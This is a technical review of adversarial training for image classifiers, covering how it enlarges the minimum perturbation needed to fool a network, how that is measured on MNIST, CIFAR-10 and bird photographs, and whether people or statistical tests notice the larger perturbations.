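Over a short enough distance, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe a training method by Elsayed and colleagues that uses this to estimate the minimum perturbation without running an attack:

d ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

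Here z_y is the score for the correct category and z_j is the score for the highest-scoring wrong category. The norm in the denominator is L1 when d is measured in L∞, as in the linear formula, and L2 when d is measured in L2. The method adds to the loss whenever this estimate falls below a chosen target.

The estimate depends on the gradient staying roughly constant all the way to the boundary. This assumption can fail badly, as in catastrophic overfitting, where the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to nearby errors. A result about deep networks therefore has to allow for changes in the gradient along the way.

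*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a training step lowers the largest loss within a perturbation budget ε, the smallest perturbation needed to reach the old largest loss cannot have shrunk. The loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is negative when the model is right, zero on the decision boundary and positive when the model is wrong. If ρ is the largest loss within the budget before the step, some perturbation within the budget reaches ρ. After the step none does, so reaching ρ cannot take a smaller perturbation than before.

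What this means for the minimum perturbation d depends on how d compares with the budget:

- If ε equals d, the worst loss within the budget is exactly zero, so ρ marks the decision boundary itself. The step moves the boundary outwards, and training directly maximises the minimum perturbation.
- If ε is smaller than d, the loss reaches ρ before it reaches the boundary. The distance to ρ is a lower bound on d, and training maximises that lower bound.
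- If ε is larger than d, the loss reaches ρ only beyond the boundary. The distance to ρ is an upper bound on d, and raising an upper bound need not raise d.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can lower the worst-case loss but shrink the minimum perturbation. Suppose the loss starts at −1 and rises in a straight line, crossing zero at a distance of 2/255 and reaching 3 at the budget of 8/255. A training step then lowers the loss at 8/255 from 3 to 2. It could do this by lowering the whole line by 1, which moves the crossing from 2/255 to 4/255. But the new curve could also climb from −1 to zero within a distance of 1/255 and then rise slowly to 2 at 8/255. This improves the worst-case loss by the same amount but halves the minimum perturbation.

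With a budget of 2, equal to the minimum perturbation, a successful step makes the loss negative at every distance up to 2, so the loss must cross zero further out. With a budget of 1, the loss stays negative up to 1, but it could then rise sharply and cross zero at 1.5 instead of 2. A larger lower bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the minimum perturbation has grown, although the model stays correct at every distance within the budget.

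In practice, the budget is often too large for the theorem's guarantee. An untrained network gets most images wrong, so their minimum perturbation is zero and any budget exceeds it. For some difficult images, the budget remains too large throughout training. The theorem implies that starting with a small budget and raising it gradually should help. In the experiments of Ding and colleagues, training at 24/255 failed with a fixed budget but succeeded with a gradually increasing one.

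MMA training chooses a separate perturbation budget for each image. It searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the current model, then updates the model to lower the loss on the perturbed image. A small enough update of this kind provably increases the minimum perturbation, provided the search has found the smallest one. For a deep network, the search can only approximate it. Images the model already misclassifies receive ordinary training, and the method stops trying to increase an image's minimum perturbation once it exceeds a chosen maximum.

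The theorem does not directly cover cross-entropy, which most adversarial training uses and which depends on all the wrong scores, not only the highest. Ding and colleagues handle this by replacing the highest wrong score with a smooth approximation that is never lower and at most log(K − 1) higher, where K is the number of categories (about 2.2 for CIFAR-10, which has ten). Training with cross-entropy then approximately maximises a lower bound on the minimum perturbation, provided the perturbation budget is no larger than the distance to the slightly stricter decision boundary defined by this approximation.

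The theorem also concerns a single image, while a training step lowers the average loss over a batch. All images share the same network weights, so moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. Xu and colleagues call this "conflicting dynamics". To address it, their method DyART, the other one that Brooks and colleagues examine, puts much more emphasis on images with small minimum perturbations. It uses a penalty that shrinks exponentially with distance and disappears beyond a chosen target.

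### Score margins and steepness

Another way to see why the minimum perturbation might grow is to ask how quickly the scores can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L·r. If this holds for every score, the top score can fall by at most L·r and the runner-up can rise by at most L·r. The score margin therefore shrinks by at most 2L·r, and for a correctly classified input

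minimum perturbation ≥ score margin / 2L

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) takes this bound from earlier work and uses it to justify training for small Lipschitz constants. For example, if no score can change faster than 10 per unit of distance, a picture with a score margin of 1.5 is safe up to 0.075 in L∞, or about 19/255. If the limit is 50 per unit, the guarantee shrinks to about 4/255.

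The factor of two allows for the worst case, in which both scores change as fast as possible in opposite directions. It is unnecessary if we directly bound how fast the difference between the scores can change. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) bases its training method on such bounds. For the two-category linear classifier, the constant for the difference is ‖w‖₁, and the resulting lower bound on the perturbation equals the true minimum. For a deep network, the lower bound is usually well below the true minimum, because the function may be steepest far from the image or in a direction that does not lead to misclassification.

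Training can raise this bound by increasing the score margin or by lowering L. Ordinary training mostly increases the margin, but it also raises L, which offsets the gain. Khromov and Singh (2023) trained a small network on a simplified digit task in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, and a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold. The score margin would have to grow as much to keep the guarantee from shrinking.

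The bound needs to hold only near each image. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) used a local version to examine how much the minimum perturbation could grow. They found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different categories were 0.212 apart in L∞. A boundary exactly halfway between categories would therefore give every training image a minimum perturbation of at least 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual budget.

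Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier with such a boundary exists whenever the categories are separated, and that its scores change slowly near the data. They conclude that the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable and comes from current training methods. The noisy example of Tsipras and colleagues differs because its categories overlap. The measurements by Yang and colleagues are good evidence that the categories in these image collections are far enough apart to allow a wide boundary. They do not show that training can find such a boundary for new images, or that a change of 27/255 never alters the correct answer.

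### Is the trained model simply smoother?

Some evidence suggests that smoother models, whose outputs change more slowly as the input changes, are harder to fool, but this doesn't establish that adversarial training works by making models smoother. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two simple networks with similar accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, one of which has a limit on its Lipschitz constant. Attackers need a larger L2 budget to fool the network with the limit, although neither network trained on attacks. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), a network trained with a penalty on its gradients had both smaller local Lipschitz estimates and fewer failures at every budget tested.

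These results show that smoothness can help, but testing the explanation requires adversarially trained models. Yang and colleagues ran such a test. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the point where the outputs changed most relative to the distance moved, then averaged these ratios across images. The table gives this measure of steepness and the accuracy under ten-step PGD for several training methods. Gradient regularisation penalises steepness without training on attacks. Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet categories.

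| Training method | CIFAR-10 steepness | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet steepness | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| PGD | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

PGD training made the CIFAR-10 model about 16 times less steep, so adversarially trained models are much smoother near the test images. Gradient regularisation made the model almost as smooth, but with half the robust accuracy. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap in robust accuracy, since the two models were within three points of each other on unaltered images. On Restricted ImageNet, the TRADES model with β = 1 was more than twice as steep as the gradient-regularised one, but its robust accuracy was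 almost 18 points higher.

The Lipschitz bound suggests why steepness alone is a poor guide to robustness. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes it ten times as steep, but the score margins grow by the same factor and every answer stays the same. A model that gives every input the same scores is perfectly smooth but useless. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) similarly argues that local smoothness is linked more directly to the stability of a model's predictions than to its robustness, which also requires the predictions to be correct.

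Away from the images, adversarial training may even make a model's output more sensitive to changes in the input. Liu and colleagues proved, under assumptions about the data, a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits its attacked training examples well. The limit rises with the budget and with the difficulty of the examples. They also trained networks on 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images and estimated an upper bound on the constant over all possible inputs. The estimated bound rose from about 290,000 at a budget of 2/255 to 940,000 at 8/255. It reached 5.7 million for training on the 10,000 hardest images, some of which were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

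These estimates should be treated with caution. Khromov and Singh found that a simple upper bound for a 50-layer network was about 40 orders of magnitude above their lower bound, and that the true steepness on realistic inputs was probably close to the lower bound. An upper bound can therefore rise a lot while the model changes little. The Lipschitz constant also grows during ordinary training, so growth during adversarial training is not by itself evidence of an effect specific to adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns the true constant, but only for models that meet its assumptions.

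A model can be flatter near its training images and steeper between them. Suppose two images with opposite labels are one unit apart, and the score has to go from +1 at the first to −1 at the second. Without adversarial training, it can fall evenly with a slope of 2. If training at ε = 0.3 keeps the score at +1 around the first image and at −1 around the second, the score has to fall within the remaining 0.4 units, which takes a slope of at least 5. The boundary can still be at the midpoint, in which case neither the flatter regions nor the steeper slope changes the minimum perturbation.

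## How much larger the perturbation becomes, in measurements

Adversarial training enlarges the minimum perturbation. On handwritten digits, it grows about fourfold in the norm used for training. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network fails on practically every image at a budget of 8/255, while a network trained with PGD at that budget still classifies nearly half of them correctly. But many images gain almost nothing, and in some other norms the minimum perturbation barely changes or even shrinks.

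### Estimating the minimum perturbation

The simplest estimate starts from a successful attack and shrinks it. Ding and colleagues run PGD once, keep the direction of the perturbation it finds, and search for the length at which the model's answer changes. If the full length changes the answer and half of it does not, they try three-quarters, and so on. This locates the boundary precisely along one direction, but the boundary may be closer in another direction.

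Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed an attack called FAB that improves the direction as well. At each step, FAB treats the network as linear around the current point and estimates where the nearest boundary would be. It moves slightly past that estimated boundary, to a point chosen to stay close to the original image. If the model misclassifies this point, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats from there. It therefore follows the boundary and finds shorter and shorter perturbations.

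One run of FAB estimates the minimum perturbation of every image, which gives the robust accuracy at every budget. PGD needs a separate run for each budget. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five budgets, PGD took almost nine hours and FAB about three and a half, with 100 restarts each.

Both methods give only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Upper bounds can mislead when comparing two models. Suppose an attack finds nearly the smallest perturbation for an ordinary model but overshoots threefold for an adversarially trained one. The measured perturbation would then be about three times larger for the second model even if the true minimum were the same for both.

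### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the search was weak. One cause of a weak search is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist nearby but the model's gradients are of little use in finding them.

Very large scores can cause it. Cross-entropy becomes almost flat when a model is extremely confident, and a computer eventually rounds its gradient to zero. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from a proposed defence that did not use adversarial training. Under PGD at 8/255, it appeared to have 90.2% robust accuracy. They then divided all its scores by a million, which changes none of its answers, and PGD cut robust accuracy to 12.9%. A larger step size brought it down to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% on the original network without any rescaling, because it uses differences between scores and its result doesn't depend on their scale. (The designers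 of the defence knew that cross-entropy suited it badly, and had themselves reported 31.4% under a different loss.)

Attacks can also overestimate the perturbation needed to fool an adversarially trained model, especially in norms the model was not trained on. Mądry and colleagues reported that the smallest L2 perturbation that fooled their MNIST network, which was trained against L∞ attacks, had a median size above 5. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the same network with a method that uses only the model's answers, not its gradients, and found a median of 1.4.

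More recent work on margin maximisation (training that aims to enlarge the minimum perturbation directly) has run into the same problem. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues tested a method from Elsayed and colleagues that estimates the distance to the boundary from a single gradient, adding a stronger penalty on small distances. The resulting network had 49.26% robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD but 0.13% under AutoAttack, which adds three other attacks. DyART, which searches for the boundary with FAB during training, scored 33.52% and 33.24% under the same two tests, so using the PGD variant alone would have favoured the less robust network.

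The size of the scores is again one plausible explanation. The simpler method divides the score margin by its steepness but treats the steepness as fixed when it updates the weights. Training can then reduce the loss by making all the scores larger, which doesn't move the boundary but weakens attacks based on cross-entropy. Brooks and colleagues tried using FAB to estimate the distance more accurately in the simpler method, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. They suspect that DyART succeeds because it calculates more accurately how a change in the weights moves the boundary. DyART also lost much more clean accuracy, finishing at 72.8%, compared with 89.2% for ordinary training.

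The practical remedy is to run several kinds of attack and keep the smallest perturbation found for each image. Schott and colleagues did this because no single attack was best against every model. Ding and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images as a check, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed. This is reassuring, but a smaller perturbation could still exist that none of the attacks found.

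### Exact minimums on a small network

For small enough networks, the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label can be bounded by proof instead of estimated with an attack. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no input within a given distance of an image gets the chosen label or returns one that does. They started from an attack's result and repeatedly halved the interval containing the true minimum until it was narrower than 0.001.

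Their MNIST network had three layers with 24 hidden units each and about 20,000 weights, and it classified 97% of digits correctly. They trained a second copy adversarially using Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases per network.

Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network and 81 for the adversarially trained one. In the 35 cases it finished for both, the average minimum L∞ perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. These minimums are proven, so gradient masking can't explain the increase and no future attack can find smaller perturbations in these cases. The result holds only for these images and networks, and the solver finished mainly on the easier cases. Over all 90 cases, using the smallest perturbation found whenever the solver ran out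 of time, the averages are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3.

On the 35 shared cases, Carlini and Wagner's attack found perturbations averaging 0.042 for the ordinary network and 0.180 for the trained one, a growth factor of 4.3. The attack overshot the true minimum by a similar proportion on both networks, so this factor is almost right. For individual images the error could be much larger, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result.

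In this small sample, the minimum perturbation shrank after adversarial training in 7 of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%.

Schott and colleagues measured nearly the same growth in a larger MNIST network, using attacks to find the perturbations. The median L∞ perturbation was 0.08 for an ordinary network and 0.34 for one that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3. MNIST may be unusually easy to protect in this norm because almost every pixel is either black or white. A network that first rounds each pixel to black or white also reached a median of 0.34 without adversarial training, although its robust accuracy at 0.3 was 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network.

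The trained network's minimum perturbations cluster closely around the budget. It resists on 88% of images at 0.30 but on only 50% at 0.34, so more than a third of all images have a minimum perturbation between those two sizes. A comparison at 0.3 favours this network, and Schott and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.35 would have strongly favoured one of their own models instead.

### The spread of minimum perturbations on CIFAR-10

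Measuring robust accuracy at several budgets shows how the minimum perturbations are distributed. Ding and colleagues did this for networks trained in different ways. They attacked every image 320 times at each budget, with ten PGD runs against the network itself and the rest against 31 other networks. They counted the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeded.

The table gives some of their results. The last column estimates the median minimum perturbation by interpolating linearly between the two nearest budgets. MMA chooses a separate budget for each image, here up to 32/255.

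| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Median (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 7.3 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 6.7 |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.11% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 0 |
| PGD, raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 32.10% | 23.76% | 9.66% | 3.6 |
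| MMA | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 7.4 |

The network trained at 8/255 misclassifies 14.9% of test images without an attack. Another 17.4% fail at perturbations between 0 and 4/255, and 21.3% between 4/255 and 8/255. The network still classifies 12.3% correctly at 16/255, twice the training budget. The median perturbation needed to cause an error is 7.3/255 across all test images, and about 8.8/255 across those the network classifies correctly without an attack.

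An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change a right answer into a wrong one for 38.7% of the images, and nearly half of these need no more than 4/255. The typical successful attack on a trained model can therefore be much smaller than the model's median minimum perturbation, because the successes exclude the most resistant images.

The best current networks do considerably better, but even for the top network on the leaderboard, about a quarter of the images have a minimum perturbation within 8/255.

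### Training with larger budgets

A larger training budget mainly raises the upper end of the distribution of minimum perturbations. When Ding and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy at 16/255 almost doubled, but clean accuracy fell by 16 points. The mean minimum perturbation, given by the area under the robust accuracy curve, rose from about 8.1/255 to 8.8/255. The median fell from 7.3/255 to 6.7/255 because many more images were misclassified without any perturbation and so had a minimum of zero.

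In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) trained the same WideResNet at a range of budgets. The median rose slowly as the training budget increased.

| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | Interpolated median (in 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 81.8% | 62.1% | 22.1% | 5.2% | 5.1 |
| 4/255 | 82.7% | 70.9% | 41.2% | 17.5% | 6.8 |
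| 8/255 | 79.2% | 71.8% | 53.7% | 35.9% | 8.8 |
| 12/255 | 71.2% | 66.2% | 54.7% | 42.1% | 9.4 |

Raising the training budget sixfold did not double the median. These accuracies come from 20-step PGD alone, so stronger attacks would probably lower them all. Sridhar and colleagues recommend training with a budget somewhat larger than the expected attack's and stopping when validation results get worse. For a smaller network facing attacks of 4/255, a training budget of 8/255 worked best.

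Ding and colleagues' PGD training failed at a fixed perturbation budget of 24/255, producing a network with 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten categories. They fixed this with a change their theorem had suggested, raising the budget linearly from zero to 24/255 over the first 50 epochs. The resulting network had 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Robust accuracy at one large budget can also be misleading. The failed network scores slightly higher than the repaired network at 24/255, and its 8.7% at 32/255 is the highest in the comparison. It is very hard to attack because it gives almost every image the same answer, so perturbing an image rarely changes the answer.

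### Images that gain almost nothing

Averages and medians hide the images whose minimum perturbation stays small despite training. Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images and estimated each one's minimum L2 perturbation after every epoch. They compared PGD training at an L2 budget of 2.5 with MMA, which stopped enlarging an image's minimum once it passed 3.0. At the start, most minimums were near zero for both networks.

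By the end, PGD training had raised the minimum perturbation above 2.5 for some images, but it was still below 0.05 for 37.8% of images. With MMA training, the share below 0.05 was 20.4%. An L2 change of 0.05 is tiny, equivalent to changing about 160 of an image's 3,072 values by one step out of 255.

This is a serious problem for the idea that adversarial training makes the remaining attacks conspicuous. If an image sits almost on the boundary, an attacker needs only a small perturbation, and a detector of large perturbations will miss it. A higher average minimum perturbation offers little protection against an attacker who can choose which image to alter, because that attacker will prefer images near the boundary.

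The 37.8% probably overstates how common such attacks would be. Ding and colleagues' definition includes images the network gets wrong without any change, which are ordinary mistakes. Their L2 budget of 2.5 is also five times the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which makes it more likely that training fails to protect difficult images. Still, the L∞ results for test images, at the standard budget of 8/255, also show a substantial group of images that fail below 4/255.

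In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) help to explain why these images are so difficult. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. They then trained one network adversarially on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest, and attacked both on those 5,000. The first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, and the second had 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still resisted many of the attacks.

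Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can fit hard images only by memorising their labels. The minimum perturbation grows around the hard images in the training set but not around new images of the same kind. When they trained networks on just the 10,000 hardest images, ordinary training still produced a usable classifier, with 77.6% clean accuracy, while PGD training reached only 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy.

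Training on hard images can even make the network less robust on the others. Leaving the 10,000 hardest images out of PGD training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. The best number of images to remove depends on the data and the budget, so Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and train the network to be less certain of their labels.

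DyART does the opposite of this advice by concentrating on the images closest to the boundary. Both approaches can raise robust accuracy, but they would leave different failures. Giving up on hard images protects easier ones better but leaves the hard ones easy to attack. DyART does address the hard images, but the memorisation results suggest that some of its gain on training images will not carry over to new ones.

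### Other norms and other kinds of change

Adversarial training may increase the size of the perturbation an attacker needs in one norm but not in another. Schott and colleagues measured the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network in three ways, one of which was the number of pixels an attacker has to change.

| Median minimum perturbation on MNIST | Ordinary network | Trained against L∞ attacks |
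|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| L2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Number of changed pixels | 9 | 4 |

The perturbation grows fourfold in L∞ but only by about a quarter in L2, and the number of changed pixels falls by more than half. The linear example, in which the trained classifier relies on fewer, stronger features, predicts this pattern. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) exploited the same weakness with an attack that penalises the sum of all pixel changes. The attack could change single pixels by more than 0.3, and it produced adversarial examples that worked across models with little visible distortion.

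In the verification study's L1 results, the average perturbation also appears to grow, but by only 8%, from 7.5 to 8.1. However, Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 L1 cases for the ordinary network, so this mostly compares attack results.

On CIFAR-10, robustness carries over better between L∞ and L2. *Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) attacked three versions of a 50-layer network with PGD. The table shows the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

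| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained against L∞ | Trained against L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget of 0.25 | 86% | 10% | 8% |
| L∞ budget of 0.03 | 96% | 44% | 52% |

Training against either norm gave most of the protection against the other. Garaev and colleagues stress that L∞ attacks did far more damage, and they see this as a failure to generalise. Much of the difference in damage probably comes from the attack budgets. In their measurements, an L∞ attack of 0.03 often moves nearly every pixel value by the full amount, so its L2 size is about 1.7, more than six times the L2 budget they compared it with.

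Adversarial training also improved accuracy on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, which are not designed as attacks, but training for the largest attacks lost most of that benefit. Sridhar and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy was 66.0% after ordinary training, 82.0% after adversarial training at 2/255, and 69.4% after adversarial training at 12/255.

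### Where people begin to err

The minimum perturbation is meaningful only if the image's correct label stays the same, and at 8/255 the label sometimes changes. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network and had three people and GPT-4 classify the altered versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

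In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong category as the network, so the attack had in effect drawn a different object. The others were too ambiguous for people to recognise the original object. It makes little sense to count either kind as a network failure, or to train a network to keep its original answer on them.

If people correctly classified every image the network did, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling the scaling study predicts for networks. The match is suggestive, but all three people belonged to the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision.

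Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The remaining 17-point gap suggests that minimum perturbations could still grow at this budget. At 16/255 or 24/255, attacks on a robust network would probably change an image's correct label more often, so low robust accuracy at those budgets is weaker evidence of errors by the network.

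## Whether people and statistical tests notice the larger perturbations

A change to an image can be noticeable in three senses. A person can see it when comparing the altered image with the original, a person can see it in the altered image alone, or a program can statistically distinguish the altered image from ordinary ones. Papers on adversarial examples often print the original and altered images side by side, but a person who checks a system's inputs normally has no original to compare them with.

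Whether a change is noticeable depends on who or what is checking and whether the original is available for comparison. If an attacker recolours a grey cat brown, anyone comparing the two pictures sees the change at once, but the new picture looks normal by itself. A faint pattern over a whole photograph may be invisible to people even when they compare it with the original, yet easy for a program to detect. A statistical test may miss a single white dot on a black background that a person spots immediately.

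### People looking for altered digits

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, measured how often people notice perturbations large enough to defeat a hardened classifier. They attacked two MNIST classifiers trained with certified defences, which come with a proof that, for a certain share of images, no perturbation below a given size can change the classifier's answer. For perturbations of size up to 0.1, the proofs guaranteed that attacks could succeed on no more than 35% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other.

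The researchers raised the budget of a 100-step PGD attack until it succeeded on most images. This required a budget of 0.31 for the first classifier (86.0% success) and 0.2 for the second (83.5%). They then showed people each altered digit next to a randomly chosen unaltered one and asked which was altered. People chose correctly 92.9% of the time at 0.31 and 87.6% at 0.2, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

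The unaltered digit in each pair was not the original of the altered one, so people couldn't find the change by comparing pixels. But seeing any clean digit makes the task easier than judging one image alone. Under the standard statistical model for such choices, 92.9% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 85% on single images, with about 15% of clean images wrongly called altered. Accuracy of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single images.

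These results apply to adversarial training only by analogy, because the defences were certified ones. The analogy is fairly close for MNIST. The median L∞ perturbation that Schott and colleagues needed to fool an adversarially trained network was 0.34, slightly more than the larger of the two budgets here. Song and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that large perturbations of digits are conspicuous, but it doesn't measure how much more conspicuous they are than the much smaller ones that fool an ordinary network, which it didn't test. MNIST may also be an easy case, since a grey pattern stands out on an almost purely black and white image.

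An attacker can also avoid large perturbations by making a new image from scratch. Song and colleagues trained a generative model to draw digits, then searched its inputs for ones that produced drawings the classifier misclassified. For the two certified classifiers, about 87% and 89% of the resulting images still looked like the intended digit to at least three of five people. In the same paired test, people picked out these images only 76.8% and 78.2% of the time.

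This attack has no original image to stay close to, so the minimum perturbation does not limit it. It succeeded 85.2% of the time against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The best published attack within the usual perturbation budget of 0.3 had succeeded on 10.4% of images. Song and colleagues caution that the two rates are not directly comparable, since their attack targeted particular wrong answers and had no limit on perturbation size. They expected generated images to become even harder for people to spot as generative models improved.

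### People looking at single photographs

A more recent experiment, published by Redgrave and Czajka in 2025, is closer to the task of checking images one at a time. They showed 330 people 50 images of birds each and asked whether each image had been altered. The images were five versions of each of ten photographs, one clean and four attacked at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the change at 1/255, but a majority noticed it at 4/255 and more than 80% did at 8/255.

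Four-fifths of the images were altered, which could have encouraged people to answer "altered" when unsure. But they failed to detect the changes at 1/255, and if they rarely called those images altered, they probably rarely called clean ones altered either. The test may still overstate what an ordinary observer would notice, because the participants had seen examples of what to look for and each saw the same bird several times.

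The same paper reports the accuracy of bird classifiers at each budget, so we can compare the size of perturbation people notice with the size an attacker needs. The table gives the results for a 50-layer network under AutoAttack. The last column is for Redgrave and Czajka's own method, which leaves the most important pixels unaltered when it generates training attacks.

| Attack budget | Do people notice? | Ordinary training | PGD training | Training that spares important pixels |
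|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.7% | 34.6% | 57.2% |
| 1/255 | Almost never | 0.2% | 27.8% | 44.0% |
| 2/255 | Poorly | 0.0% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| 4/255 | Mostly | 0.0% | 13.4% | 13.7% |
| 8/255 | Over 80% of the time | 0.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

An attacker can fool the ordinary network on practically every image with a change that people almost never see. PGD training removes most of these opportunities but severely reduces clean accuracy. Among the images that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack within 8/255, about 59% need a budget above 2/255. The other 41% fail at budgets where people are poor at noticing the change, much like the CIFAR-10 images that still fail under tiny changes.

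This calculation assumes that changes of the same size are equally visible whichever network the attacker targets. Redgrave and Czajka name the two kinds of network they attacked for the survey, but don't say how they trained them. If perturbations against an adversarially trained network look different, the rates could differ too.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to small perturbations matters most where a human operator could spot the larger ones. Their method fits this priority, since on the bird photographs it did better than PGD training at 1/255 and 2/255 but worse at 8/255, where people usually notice the perturbation. The advantage at small perturbations depends on the network and the data. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the two methods were nearly equal at 2/255, with about 76% robust accuracy, and PGD training was nine points better at 8/255.

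### Statistical tests on batches of images

A program can compare a batch of incoming images with the training data and test whether both could come from the same source. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, did this using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = max over f of [ average of f over batch 1 − average of f over batch 2 ]

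Here f can be any function from a chosen family of smooth functions of the image. If some function in the family has a much higher average on one batch than on the other, the two batches probably come from different sources. The test repeatedly resamples the available images to measure how much the distance varies by chance. It flags a batch when a distance as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

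The table gives MMD and a related measure, the energy distance, for sets of 1,000 MNIST images. The first row compares unaltered test images with training images.

| Change to the images | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| FGSM, budget 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Attack that changes about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 137.6 |
| Attack that changes about one pixel | 0.100 | 130.7 |
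| Mirror image | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Blur | 1.021 | 128.5 |

Raising the FGSM budget about fourfold more than doubled the MMD. At a budget of 0.275, 50 images per batch were enough for the test to flag all 200 altered batches, while it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean batches. The test needed 100 images per batch for the attack that changes a few well-chosen pixels, and it could not reliably detect the attack that changes about one pixel even with 500.

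These results support the idea that larger perturbations are easier to detect, if "larger" means a larger change to every pixel. Adversarial training against L∞ attacks forces attackers who keep using L∞ attacks to make such changes. But Schott and colleagues found on MNIST that the same training can reduce the number of pixels an attacker must change. An attacker who switches to changing a few pixels would therefore find it easier to fool the trained network and to evade this test.

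An unusual image is also not always an attack. By MMD, blurred digits were further from the training data than any adversarial digits, and mirrored digits were about as far away as those from the weaker FGSM attack. Blurring barely changed the energy distance, so the result depends heavily on the measure. A service that receives many poor photographs would have to establish what is normal for its users before such a test would be very useful.

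The test also can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial, so it can't be used to block individual images. It could reveal a sustained attack, but it is less likely to flag a batch if the attacker hides a few altered images among many clean ones.

### Detectors for single images

Grosse and colleagues detected adversarial images one at a time by adding an extra category for them to the classifier and training it on examples of attacks. Their MNIST network, trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.275, put 99.8% of FGSM images with a budget of 0.2 in the extra category, and all of those with budgets above 0.5. It also wrongly put about 0.5% of clean digits there.

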